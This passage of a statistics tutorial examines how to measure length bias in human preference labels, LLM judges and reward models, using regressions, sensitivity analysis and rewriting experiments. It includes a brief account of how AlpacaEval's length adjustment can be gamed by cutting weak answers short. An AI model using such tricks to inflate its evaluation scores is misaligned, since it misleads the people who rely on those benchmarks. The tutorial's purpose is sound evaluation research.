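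More surprisingly, the estimates of *γ* show that all six judges favoured shorter responses, relative to people, in both datasets. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge behind AlpacaEval, did too, although correcting for length had brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to people's votes. Maia Polo and colleagues think the conflict arises because AlpacaEval compares whole models while Bridge compares individual responses.

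Noise in the judge's scores could also produce this result. The equation for the judge's score has no error term, so it assumes that the covariates explain every departure from the human score. Suppose a judge rewards length exactly as people do, by 0.5 per standard deviation, but half of the remaining variation in its scores is noise. Only half of any difference in its scores then reflects a real difference in the human score. The best prediction is

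human score = 0.5 × judge's score + 0.25 × length difference

In Bridge's terms, *β* is 2 and *γ* is −0.5, so the judge appears to undervalue length when it does not. The results fit this explanation. On Chatbot Arena, *γ* was −2.05 for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model and probably a noisy judge, but only −0.54 for GPT-4.1. Bridge simulates a violation of its equation, but the simulation makes the effect of the covariates nonlinear and adds no noise to the judge's score.

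The grader-by-length interaction avoids this problem because the judge's label is an outcome in that regression, not a covariate. The interaction shows whether length affects the judge's choices more than people's, while Bridge shows whether people prefer the longer response among pairs that the judge scores the same.

### When people are the wrong standard

If the interaction is zero, the judge has the same length preference as the people in the data, including any mistakes behind it. A judge that perfectly matched the clinicians who favoured longer medical answers would pass this test, even though the longer answers contained more safety failures.

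*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts the human standard. The researchers made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery, and took the majority choice of three people as correct. An ideal model would therefore choose the flattering response about as often as people do. When the researchers retrained reward models to penalise such features, the models' disagreement with people about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. By the human standard this made the models worse, because they had already chosen flattering responses less often than people did, but many developers would call the change an improvement.

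Human votes may also favor longer outputs for reasons we cannot determine from the data. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench*, people chose the better output 66.9% of the time, and it was nearly always the longer one. A larger gap in length did not clearly make them more likely to choose it. They may have been responding to length or to quality, and a judge trained to match their votes could learn to favor either.

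The human preference for length also varies between datasets, so a judge has no single preference to match. The effect of length on expert voters was −1.2 points in SciArena and +21.4 in ResearchQA. Compared with these voters, a judge with a coefficient of 10 points would look biased towards length in SciArena and against it in ResearchQA.

Maia Polo and colleagues point out that their method works with any reference labels, such as a consensus of several annotators. The interaction does too. Suppose specialists check every claim in the 1,000 invented pairs, and their choices have a length coefficient of 3 points. By the specialists' standard, the judge's coefficient of 12 is 9 points too high, and the original graders' coefficient of 8 is 5 points too high. Correcting the judge to match the original graders would remove only 4 of those 9 points.

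## What the controls cannot separate

The length coefficient of 0.08 in the invented dataset may partly reflect response quality, which the dataset does not record. An analyst can calculate how much of the coefficient quality would account for under different assumptions.

### Omitted quality

Suppose specialists score the quality of every response, and the analyst standardises the quality difference like the other two. The full regression is

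label = *a* + *τ* × length + *β* × similarity + *γ* × quality + error

Quality is related to length and similarity in these responses, and a second regression describes how:

quality = *c* + *δ* × length + *ψ* × similarity + remainder

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

label = (*a* + *γc*) + (*τ* + *γδ*) × length + (*β* + *γψ*) × similarity + (error + *γ* × remainder)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with length and similarity, so least squares finds exactly these coefficients when the analyst leaves quality out. This puts the length coefficient off by *γδ*. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) describe this error as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance", where impact is how much quality changes the label and imbalance is how much better the longer responses are.

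Suppose that one standard deviation of quality raises A's chance of winning by 12 percentage points (*γ* = 0.12), and that, at the same prompt similarity, a response one standard deviation longer is on average half a standard deviation better (*δ* = 0.5). Omitting quality then adds 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 to the length coefficient, so only 0.02 of the 0.08 comes from length itself.

The estimated effect of length can also be too low. In the clinicians' comparisons, the longer responses had more safety failures. If clinicians penalised those failures, a regression without a safety score would understate how much they liked length.

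### How strong the omitted variable must be

Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value shows how strong an omitted variable would have to be to remove an estimate completely. It needs only the coefficient's *t*-value, which is the coefficient divided by its ordinary standard error, and the degrees of freedom, which are the number of pairs minus the number of coefficients (including the intercept):

*f* = *t* / √(degrees of freedom)

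robustness value = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²)

For length in the invented dataset, *t* is 0.08 / 0.0168 = 4.75 with 997 degrees of freedom, which gives an *f* of 0.15 and a robustness value of 14%. The robustness value for similarity is 9%.

An omitted variable could reduce the length coefficient to zero if it explained 14% of the variation in length that similarity does not explain, and 14% of the variation in the labels that length and similarity do not explain. A variable that explained less than 14% of each could not. The threshold for making the 95% interval include zero is lower, at 8.5% of each.

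An omitted variable can also be strong on one side and weak on the other.

| Omitted variable | Share of remaining length variation it explains | Share of remaining label variation it explains | Length coefficient with it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong on both sides | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| Quality, as in the example above | 22% | 4.5% | 0.02 |
| Explains every label perfectly | 2.2% | 100% | 0 |
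| As strong as similarity, but unrelated to it | 19% | 1.3% | 0.05 |

The quality variable in the second row explains less than 5% of the remaining variation in labels, but adding it removes three quarters of the length effect.

Whether a robustness value of 14% is reassuring depends on what determined the response lengths. Cinelli and Hazlett's example, which estimates how being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace, has almost the same value, 13.9%. They could argue that within a village the attackers singled out women but otherwise chose victims almost at random, and that no omitted variable was likely to matter more than gender. An omitted variable as strong as gender would not have removed the effect. Response lengths are not close to random in this way, because people and models write more when a question needs more.

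Quality could easily explain 14% of the remaining variation in labels. In Oprea and Bâra's study, a reward model given only the text predicted 72% of people's choices. With equal numbers of each label, predictions that accurate have a correlation of about 0.44 with the labels and explain about 19% of their variation. It is less clear whether quality also explains 14% of the variation in length, which would require a correlation of about 0.37 between quality and length.

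The last row of the table compares the omitted variable with a measured one, similarity. The comparison has to account for the fact that omitting one variable also distorts the coefficients of the others. Here, similarity's coefficient would rise from 5 points to about 6 if the omitted variable were included. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a case with no true effect, in which the omitted variable was exactly as strong as a measured one. An informal comparison that ignored the distortion reduced the estimate from 0.5 to 0.31, while the correct calculation reduced it to zero. They also warn that a weak benchmark makes a result look robust. Similarity is probably a weak benchmark for quality, so the 5 points left in that row are only weak evidence that the result is robust.

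*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods for comparing measured and omitted variables can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the two are correlated, as prompt similarity and quality almost certainly are.

Collecting more labels does not separate length from quality. With 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000, the *t*-value would be ten times as large, but *f* and the robustness value would stay the same. To separate length from quality, the analyst has to measure quality or run an experiment that changes length while keeping the content fixed.

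### Traits that lengthen a response

Controlling for length can also remove part of the effect an analyst wants to measure. Suppose that adding a concrete example to a response directly raises its chance of winning by 3 percentage points and also makes it 60 words longer. If graders reward length itself by 8 points per 120 words, the extra words add another 4 points. A developer deciding whether the model should give examples needs the total effect, 7 points, but a regression that includes length gives only the direct effect, 3 points. This is overcontrol, because the regression removes the part of the example's effect that comes from added length.

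Controlling for a mediator can even create an effect where none exists. Suppose graders care only about quality, by 12 points per standard deviation. Warmth and quality are unrelated, and both make responses longer:

length = 0.5 × warmth + 0.6 × quality + other influences

All three variables are standardised. A regression on warmth alone correctly gives a coefficient of zero. Adding length changes the estimates to −4.8 points for warmth and +9.6 for length, although graders care about neither. At equal length, the warmer response is usually weaker, and the warmth coefficient reflects that weakness.

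The data cannot show whether length is a mediator or a confounder. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that both produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test. The analyst has to decide between them from knowledge of how people or models wrote the responses.

### PRISM-X with and without length

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Each extra 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The table uses this figure to estimate what each model's odds would have been, relative to the generic model, if only response length had affected them. The last column divides the actual odds by that estimate.

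| Model | Average opening response, in characters | Odds of being chosen | Odds expected from length alone | Remaining odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 306 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on many people's preferences | 355 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Adapted to the individual | 355 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Given a description of the user | 262 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

This calculation is rough, because the figure of 1.57 may partly reflect differences between the models. But it agrees with Kirk and colleagues' regressions, in which the individually adapted model kept a clear advantage at equal length and the other two models moved closer to the generic one.

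A developer deciding which of these models to release should use the odds without the length control, because users will get the responses at their usual length. A researcher who wants to know whether the training did more than make the model wordier is better served by the odds with the control. Those odds do not show how the models would compare if they were told to write equally long responses, because that instruction would change the content too.

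Controlling for length hardly matters for a third question, whether adapting a model to the individual is better than training it on everyone's preferences together. Responses from both models averaged about 355 characters, so the control can't explain the small difference in preference between them or make it more certain. The individually adapted model had 1.12 times the odds of being preferred, with a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.054 after it.

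Overcontrol is a greater concern in the regression on traits. With length held constant, each extra point on a ten-point scale of specific detail raised the rating of a whole conversation by 4.9 points out of 100. Flattery and agreement raised it by 2.3 points, and relationship-seeking by 1.1. Kirk and colleagues included length so that these traits would not stand in for wordiness. But specific detail takes words, so the 4.9 points exclude any effect it has by making responses longer. Conversation length may also be partly a result of the preference.

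Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as an undesirable mediator in length-controlled AlpacaEval. They list as a limitation the assumption that leaderboard users want to compare models at equal length. Their regression includes the difficulty of each instruction, which removes one shared cause of length and winning. It does not include how much a model knew about each question, which could also affect both.

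### Controlling for similarity can remove relevance

The same problem arises with prompt similarity. Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale in the fridge, and how should I store it?" A response that answers both parts will usually be more similar to the prompt than one that answers only the first. A regression that holds similarity constant compares the complete answer with an incomplete one that is equally similar for another reason, perhaps because it restates the question.

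In the invented dataset, controlling for similarity lowered the length coefficient from 10 points to 8. If longer responses were more similar to the prompt because they answered more of the question, the control removed 2 points that came from useful extra words. If they mostly repeated the prompt, 8 points is a better estimate of how much graders like extra words apart from that repetition.

A single similarity score cannot distinguish a response that answers more of the question from one that repeats its wording. The analyst could add one column for how many parts of the question each response answers and another for whether it opens by restating the prompt. If relevance is part of the effect of interest, the analyst could leave the first column out of the regression.

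### Is the preference for length legitimate?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that corrections for length often go too far, because some questions call for long answers and others for short ones. They compared an ordinary reward model with three length-corrected ones, all trained on WebGPT data. Two of the corrections treated every prompt alike. The third, their own, split the reward into a quality part and a length part, then used the prompt to decide how much the length part should count.

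| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Trained on data balanced for length | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN (separates length from quality) | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adjusts for the prompt | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two uniform corrections lowered accuracy, while the adaptive one raised it slightly. Bu and colleagues conclude that the uniform corrections removed a legitimate preference.

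However, accuracy here means agreement with the human labels. If those labels are biased towards length, removing the bias will lower accuracy even when the correction is right. Splitting the pairs into two groups doesn't show whether the correction is right either, because Bu and colleagues sorted them by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. If the "length-sensitive" pairs are mainly those where the longer response won, any model that stops favouring length will make more errors on them, whether or not the questions called for long answers. Questions are also hard to classify by reading them. The paper's example of a request for a longer answer is "Explain to me like I'm five", which could just as well call for a short one.

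A later test is more convincing. Bu and colleagues trained chatbots with the reward models and had GPT-4o compare the responses. The chatbot trained with the adaptive correction won 37% of its comparisons with the one trained on the ordinary reward model, lost 28% and tied the rest. Its responses were also shorter on average (228 compared with 261), so a preference for longer responses cannot explain why it won more often.

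The right length therefore probably depends on the prompt, which also fits the variation between tasks on Arena. But a preference that varies with the prompt may still be a bias by an outside standard such as correctness. A regression can allow for the variation with an interaction between length and task. Subtracting one average coefficient everywhere would correct too much where readers need detail and too little where they don't.

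### Noisy controls

A control works only as well as its measurement. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from what it is supposed to measure, with random error making up the rest. Suppose a perfect measure of similarity would give coefficients of 0.08 for length and 0.05 for similarity, with a correlation of 0.4 between the two covariates. If the available measure has a reliability of 0.6, its correlation with length falls to 0.4 × √0.6 = 0.31, and the slope for similarity alone falls from 0.082 to 0.082 × √0.6 = 0.064. The normal equations become

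0.100 = *b*₁ + 0.31*b*₂

0.064 = 0.31*b*₁ + *b*₂

The solution is *b*₁ = 0.089 and *b*₂ = 0.036. Pairs with the same measured similarity difference can have different true similarity differences, and the longer response is usually truly more similar to the prompt. The regression therefore attributes part of the similarity effect to length.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Hot weather increases both, so they have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, reduces it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings still left a false link 92% of the time.

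Larger samples make such false findings more common, because they shrink the standard error without removing the bias. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the predictor has no effect of its own, both measures have a reliability of 0.8, and the underlying correlations are only 0.2. A sample of 30,000, which is smaller than some preference datasets, still gives a false positive 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

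When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values. This table shows the results for the invented dataset, with 8 and 5 points now treated as the estimates from the noisy measure and length assumed to have no measurement error.

| Assumed reliability of the similarity measure | Corrected length coefficient | Corrected similarity coefficient |
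|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.8 | 7.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.6 | 6.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 0.4 | 3.0 points | 11.1 points |

At a reliability of 0.6, similarity has a larger coefficient than length, so which effect is larger depends on the reliability of the similarity measure, which preference studies rarely report. An analyst with several similarity measures can estimate their reliability from how well they agree, using a structural equation model that treats each measure as a noisy version of the same hidden quantity. If the measures share an error, such as a dependence on length, the estimate will be too high.

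LLM scores for quality or style have the same weakness. Kirk and colleagues had a model score 50 conversations three times on each trait, and agreement across the scorings ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. That rules out much random error, but a model that always overrates long responses would also score consistently.

### Curved effects

If the effect of length is curved, a linear length term leaves part of it in the errors, and the coefficient on another covariate can absorb that part. Suppose every 120 extra words add 8 points up to a difference of 240 words, and further words add nothing, but the regression applies the same slope throughout. When response A is 480 words longer than response B, the regression gives A an advantage of 32 points, but the real advantage is 16. If responses with tables are often that much longer than their rivals, a negative coefficient on tables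 will bring the predictions closer to the labels, even if graders do not care about tables.

Comparing A's actual win rate with the model's predictions at different length differences can reveal such a curve. If the pairs are split by length difference into ten groups of 100, the gap between actual and predicted win rates in each group has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only a large error would stand out in a single group. A run of negative gaps at one end of the range and positive gaps at the other is also a warning.

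If the check shows a curve, the regression needs another length term. The cube of the length difference can work because it changes sign when A and B swap places, which lets it bend the two ends of the line in opposite directions. The square stays the same after a swap, so it doesn't help when the pairs are randomly ordered.

The difference in length may also be the wrong quantity to control for. Responses of 150 and 50 words differ by as much as responses of 900 and 800, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment extra words helped short answers and slightly hurt very long ones. The analyst can allow for this by adding the difference between the squared lengths, *A*² − *B*², to the regression. This term equals (*A* − *B*) × (*A* + *B*), so the effect of each extra word can vary with how long the two responses are.

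Cinelli and Hazlett treat a control's unmodelled nonlinear effect as an omitted variable. The robustness value for the coefficient on tables therefore covers errors in the shape of the length effect as well as missing covariates. But if the analyst can plot the curve, it is better to model it.

### Pairs that never match in length

A regression can estimate preferences between responses of equal length even if the data contain no such pairs. It does so by extending the fitted line or curve, and the estimate may depend almost entirely on that extension.

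AlpacaEval's length adjustment can be gamed by cutting weak answers short. Dubois and colleagues tested this on GPT-4's answers. They kept only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The resulting set had a win rate of 3.7% before the length adjustment. The adjustment raised it to 25.9% without the penalty on large length coefficients, and to 12.2% with it. The few answers of normal length were all good, so the regression wrongly predicted that the others would have been good at that length too.

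Comparing pairs within groups does not solve the problem if a group is nearly empty. Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging a model's win rate over two groups, one where its answers were longer than the baseline's and one where they were shorter. The same kind of tampering raised that score by 40.8 points, because a handful of selected answers could determine half of it.

The same gap can occur in data that nobody has manipulated. On AlpacaEval, Falcon-7B-Instruct's answers averaged 478 characters, while the baseline's averaged 2,049. Adjusting for length raised its win rate from 2.1% to 4.0%. The adjusted figure predicts how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, but probably few of them were long enough to test that prediction.

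The simplest check is to count the pairs whose responses nearly match in length. If the length differences in the invented dataset follow a bell curve, about 200 of the 1,000 pairs are within 30 words of each other. The analyst can estimate the similarity coefficient again from those pairs alone, where the shape of the length effect hardly matters. The new estimate will be less precise, but a very different result would suggest that the full regression's estimate depends more on the form of its equation than on comparable pairs. If the analyst is comparing two models, each needs to win some of the nearly matched pairs and lose some.

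The most useful pairs for separating length from similarity are those where the longer response is less similar to the prompt. If the differences in length and similarity within pairs are normally distributed, about 37% of pairs are like this when the correlation between the two differences is 0.4, and about 14% when it is 0.9.

### When a correction shifts the problem

Analysts often estimate a length effect so they can remove it from a reward model and train a chatbot on the corrected reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace one bias with another.

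One correction they study uses regression. In the standard case, the analyst regresses the reward on several features and subtracts the length coefficient multiplied by length. If the analyst then runs the same regression on the same responses, the length coefficient is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This result follows by construction, so it doesn't show whether the correction works on the new responses the chatbot learns to write, in which the features may be related differently.

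A small calculation shows how the problem can arise even when every coefficient is right. Suppose a reward rises by 8 units per standard deviation of length and 5 per standard deviation of confidence, and confident responses tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.4. Standard training rewards the chatbot but penalises it for moving too far from its original writing. If the features follow a bell curve, the shift in confidence is proportional to

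confidence coefficient + correlation × length coefficient

With the original reward, the shift towards confidence is 5 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.8. Removing the length coefficient nearly triples it to 5, although the coefficient on confidence is unchanged. For similarity, with a correlation of +0.4 with length and the same coefficient of 5, the shift would fall from 8.2 to 5. Removing the length effect therefore increases the shift towards features that are more common in short responses and reduces the shift towards those more common in long ones.

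Lamparth and colleagues saw a change of the first kind in a real chatbot. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model while subtracting a penalty for every token, using three penalty settings with four training runs each. The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the chatbot express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so training alone did not cause the change.

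Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. A tester can distinguish them by measuring several features of the responses that the chatbot produces after training. Of 30 published works on corrections that they reviewed, none reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it or overcorrecting.

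The proof shows that the usual tests could miss a failure, but it does not show that failures are common. The review found that evidence was missing, which does not mean that the 30 corrections failed. The chatbot experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it does not show how often a length penalty causes overconfidence.

Despite this result, a length coefficient can still describe existing labels correctly. The result matters when someone uses the coefficient to change a reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on new responses, starting from at least two different models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside accuracy. An analyst could also collect labels for pairs of the new responses and refit the regression with prompt similarity as a covariate, because a chatbot that can no longer gain reward by writing more might still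 gain it by restating the question.

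## Testing the estimates by changing the responses

An analyst can separate length from quality by taking one response, writing a longer version that makes the same points, and asking graders which they prefer. Both versions are equally correct and complete, so unmeasured differences in quality cannot distort the result as they can in a regression. The analyst randomly chooses which version appears on the left.

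Suppose the analyst pads responses from the invented dataset with 120 words that add nothing, and the padded version wins 52% of the time. The estimated direct effect of length is then 2 percentage points, compared with 8 in the regression. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the padding may have had no effect, but an effect of 8 points is very unlikely. The 6-point gap between the two estimates has a standard error of √(1.7² + 1.6²), or 2.3 points. Most of the regression's length effect would therefore come from something that longer responses usually have and padding lacks, such as useful information.

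Testing repetition of the prompt takes more care, because a sentence that restates the question also adds length. The other version needs an equally long sentence that does not repeat the prompt. For the bread question, the analyst could put either of these at the start of response B:

- "You asked why bread goes stale faster in the fridge."
- "There is a fairly simple answer to this, as follows."

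Both have 10 words. The restatement raises the share of the prompt's words that B repeats from one in nine to seven in nine, while the filler leaves it unchanged. If the version with the restatement wins more often, graders are rewarding the repetition itself. This test adapts the query-word experiments on search passages to chat responses.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to compare only responses of similar length. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval, to do this. It reuses the answers from their word-limit experiment, which fall into five 200-word ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. AdapAlpaca compares a model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same range, instead of with AlpacaEval's usual baseline.

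The researchers tried this on answers that GPT-4 wrote under three different instructions. The table shows how often those answers won.

| Instruction | People, usual baseline | People, matched length | GPT-4 judge, matched length | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

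People preferred the detailed answers about 62% of the time before the answers were matched for length, and about 56% afterwards. So about half of the detailed answers' lead over 50% depended on comparing them with shorter ones.

Hu and colleagues criticise length-controlled AlpacaEval for differing by up to 24 points from people's choices in comparisons with the usual baseline, but length still influences those choices. Length-controlled AlpacaEval differs from people's choices at matched length by 6, 2 and 10 points. The GPT-4 judge's win rates at matched length differ from people's by only about 1 point.

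The researchers also used AdapAlpaca on Tülu 2, an open chatbot, before and after training on preference labels. The training made its answers about 40% longer. Its win rate rose by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, depending on model size, and by 3.2 to 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained. In log-odds, 53% to 67% remained. The share is larger in points because the chatbot started with higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, and at these low win rates the same improvement in log-odds adds more points when the starting rate is higher.

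Matching in ranges of 200 words is coarse, because a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. It also changes the content of the reference answer, since GPT-4 has to leave things out to stay under 200 words. AdapAlpaca therefore shows whether a model beats GPT-4 at a similar length, not how much graders prefer longer answers.

An analyst with existing labels can match responses on length without writing new ones, but has to discard most of the pairs. In the invented data, keeping only the 200 or so pairs whose responses differ by at most 30 words would raise the standard error of a win rate from 1.6 to 3.5 points. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative, with too many maths questions, for example, if maths answers tend to be similar in length. The analyst can check this by comparing the prompts in the kept and discarded pairs, and by repeating the analysis with a larger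 length difference allowed.

### Rewriting to add one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, so that they could compare models' preferences with people's. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the versions in 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while a majority of people preferred it in only 33.7%. The standard error for people is about 5 points, so they clearly did not favour the extra length. People could also call a tie, so most did not necessarily choose the shorter version in the remaining pairs, and the gap between people and reward models may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

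Lists gave a different result. The reward models chose the version with lists in almost 90% of pairs, but people chose it about as often as the models did. Without the human choices for comparison, lists would have looked like the reward models' worst bias.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the better response was free of padding, jargon and vagueness. This reduced the share of pairs in which the models preferred the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%, which is closer to the human rate. But the models' rate of disagreement with people fell by only 3.6 percentage points, so they favoured length less overall without becoming much better at predicting which long responses people liked.

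One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to change only length. The short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and cortisol. It adds information and uses much denser vocabulary, and either could have affected people's choices.

### Rewriting both versions

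When language models rewrite a response, they also make changes that nobody asked for, such as fixing typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting each response twice. To study length, the analyst has a model lengthen a short response, then shorten the result. The analyst compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Because the model wrote both, its unrequested changes should affect them equally.

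They tested this on film reviews by estimating how starting with a vowel affects the reward, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, zero.

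The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

With real reward models, the double rewrite gave a much smaller length effect than simply comparing the average rewards of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may come mostly from such simple comparisons. Their suggestion goes too far for studies that compare responses to the same prompt or control for other features, because the simple comparison does neither.

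Double rewriting also assumes that the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions. This is plausible for typos but doubtful for length, since a model may add facts when it lengthens a response and drop them when it shortens one. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting, but their exercise example still contained new facts. Rewrites can be uneven for other features too. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an LLM judge scored simple rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 for adding a feature and 8.0 for removing one.

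People can check for these changes by reading a sample of pairs and marking whether either version contains a fact, an example or a mistake that the other lacks. They should not say which version they prefer. If they find new facts in a fifth of the padded responses, the analyst should fix or remove those pairs before collecting preference labels.

### Useless words and useful detail

Even perfect padding measures only the effect of words that add nothing. If padded responses win 52% of the time, responses with fuller explanations could still win more or less often. Padding can also annoy graders, which would hide a real preference for longer responses.

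*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests how easily padding misleads a judge. GPT-4o makes the worse response in each pair about 50% longer, with instructions to add redundant phrasing but no new facts. If the judge then picks the worse response more often, the padding has probably misled it. However, GPT-4o rewrites only the worse response, so its writing style may explain part of the change. The analyst can avoid this by having GPT-4o reword the better response too, at its original length.

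*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how LLM judges respond to both useless and useful extra length. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 25, one response was complete and the other was the same text cut short. The table shows how often each judge chose the padded response minus how often it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded response |
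|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points |

All five judges chose the complete response over the cut one at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o therefore favored extra content but not extra words, while Llama favored both. A regression on ordinary labels could give these two judges similar length coefficients, because longer responses usually contain more content.

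Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but with 50 pairs the standard error could be as high as 14 points, so Claude may have had no preference. The responses that were cut short are also an easy test, because text that stops abruptly looks broken. A harder test would remove one complete point from a response or add one useful example.

### Searching for features nobody thought to measure

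All these designs need someone to choose a feature first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated this step by looking for features that a reward model favours and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not.

1. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests features that might explain the high scores.
2. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
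3. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge chooses between them.
4. A language model proposes variations on the most promising features, and the search repeats steps 2 and 3.

The search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, used prompts on 20 topics and produced 17 candidates. On new prompts, 10 of these passed a strict significance test for both the reward model and the judge.

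The strangest feature the search found came from a single response that contained a typo. The table shows how the search developed this feature, and the last column gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the version with it.

| Feature | Average change in reward | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
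| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

An analyst would be unlikely to include the spacing between words as a covariate. The search can also show where a regression needs an interaction. For example, the reward model favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of prompts.

Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies in the final tests, so that the peculiarities of one model would be less likely to produce a false result. But the method is not suited to measuring the effect of length, because the rewriters are instructed to leave length roughly unchanged. It also misses any bias that the reward model and the judge share, such as scoring confident answers too highly.

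### Training on altered pairs

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used altered pairs of responses to find and then reduce a reward model's preference for length. The study started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. GPT-4o mini then wrote versions of these responses with the same content at different lengths, and others with different content at similar lengths.

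The same-content versions show whether a choice was due to length. When the reward model preferred a long response A to a short response B, the researchers replaced A with a version cut to B's length and checked whether the choice flipped. They ran several such tests per pair, and in 47% of pairs the choice flipped in more than half of the tests.

The share is probably lower in preference data in general, because the researchers selected pairs in which the longer response had won. Some choices may also have flipped because the two rewards were so close that any rewording could reverse the choice. Rewording A without changing its length would show how often that happens.

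Kim and colleagues then retrained the reward model on about 412,000 altered pairs. Some pairs trained it to score B above the shortened A, and others trained it to score a response above an equally long version with worse content.

The test used Arena votes in which people had chosen a much shorter response. The original reward model agreed with people in only 25% of these pairs, so it chose the longer response three times out of four. After retraining it agreed in 49%, which is about chance. Its accuracy on a general benchmark was also close to chance, at 49% before retraining and 51% after. These results show that retraining removed the model's preference for length on these pairs, but they don't show that it learned to judge content.

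The chatbots trained with the two reward models provide better evidence. The one trained with the new reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than the other's, yet it won 32.6% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent, while the other won 28.5%. The 4-point gain could be due to chance, but the shorter answers did not clearly reduce the win rate.

An automatic filter checked whether the rewrites had kept fixed what they were supposed to, and accepted about 99% of them. Either GPT-4o mini almost never failed at this or the filter missed many failures. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs would help determine which.

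### Combining a regression with an experiment

An analyst can run the regression on the responses graders saw and use the experiment to isolate the effect of one change, without collecting a second large dataset.

1. Fit the regression to the existing labels.
2. Draw a random sample of responses. Picking ones that look easy to pad could bias the result.
3. Write three versions of each response: one reworded at the same length, one with 120 words of padding, and one with 120 words of useful detail.
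4. Have people check the content of the versions, and measure each version's similarity to the prompt.
5. Ask the same kind of graders, with the same instructions as before, to compare each longer version with the reworded one in random order.
6. Report the regression estimate, the experimental estimates and the gap between them, with standard errors.

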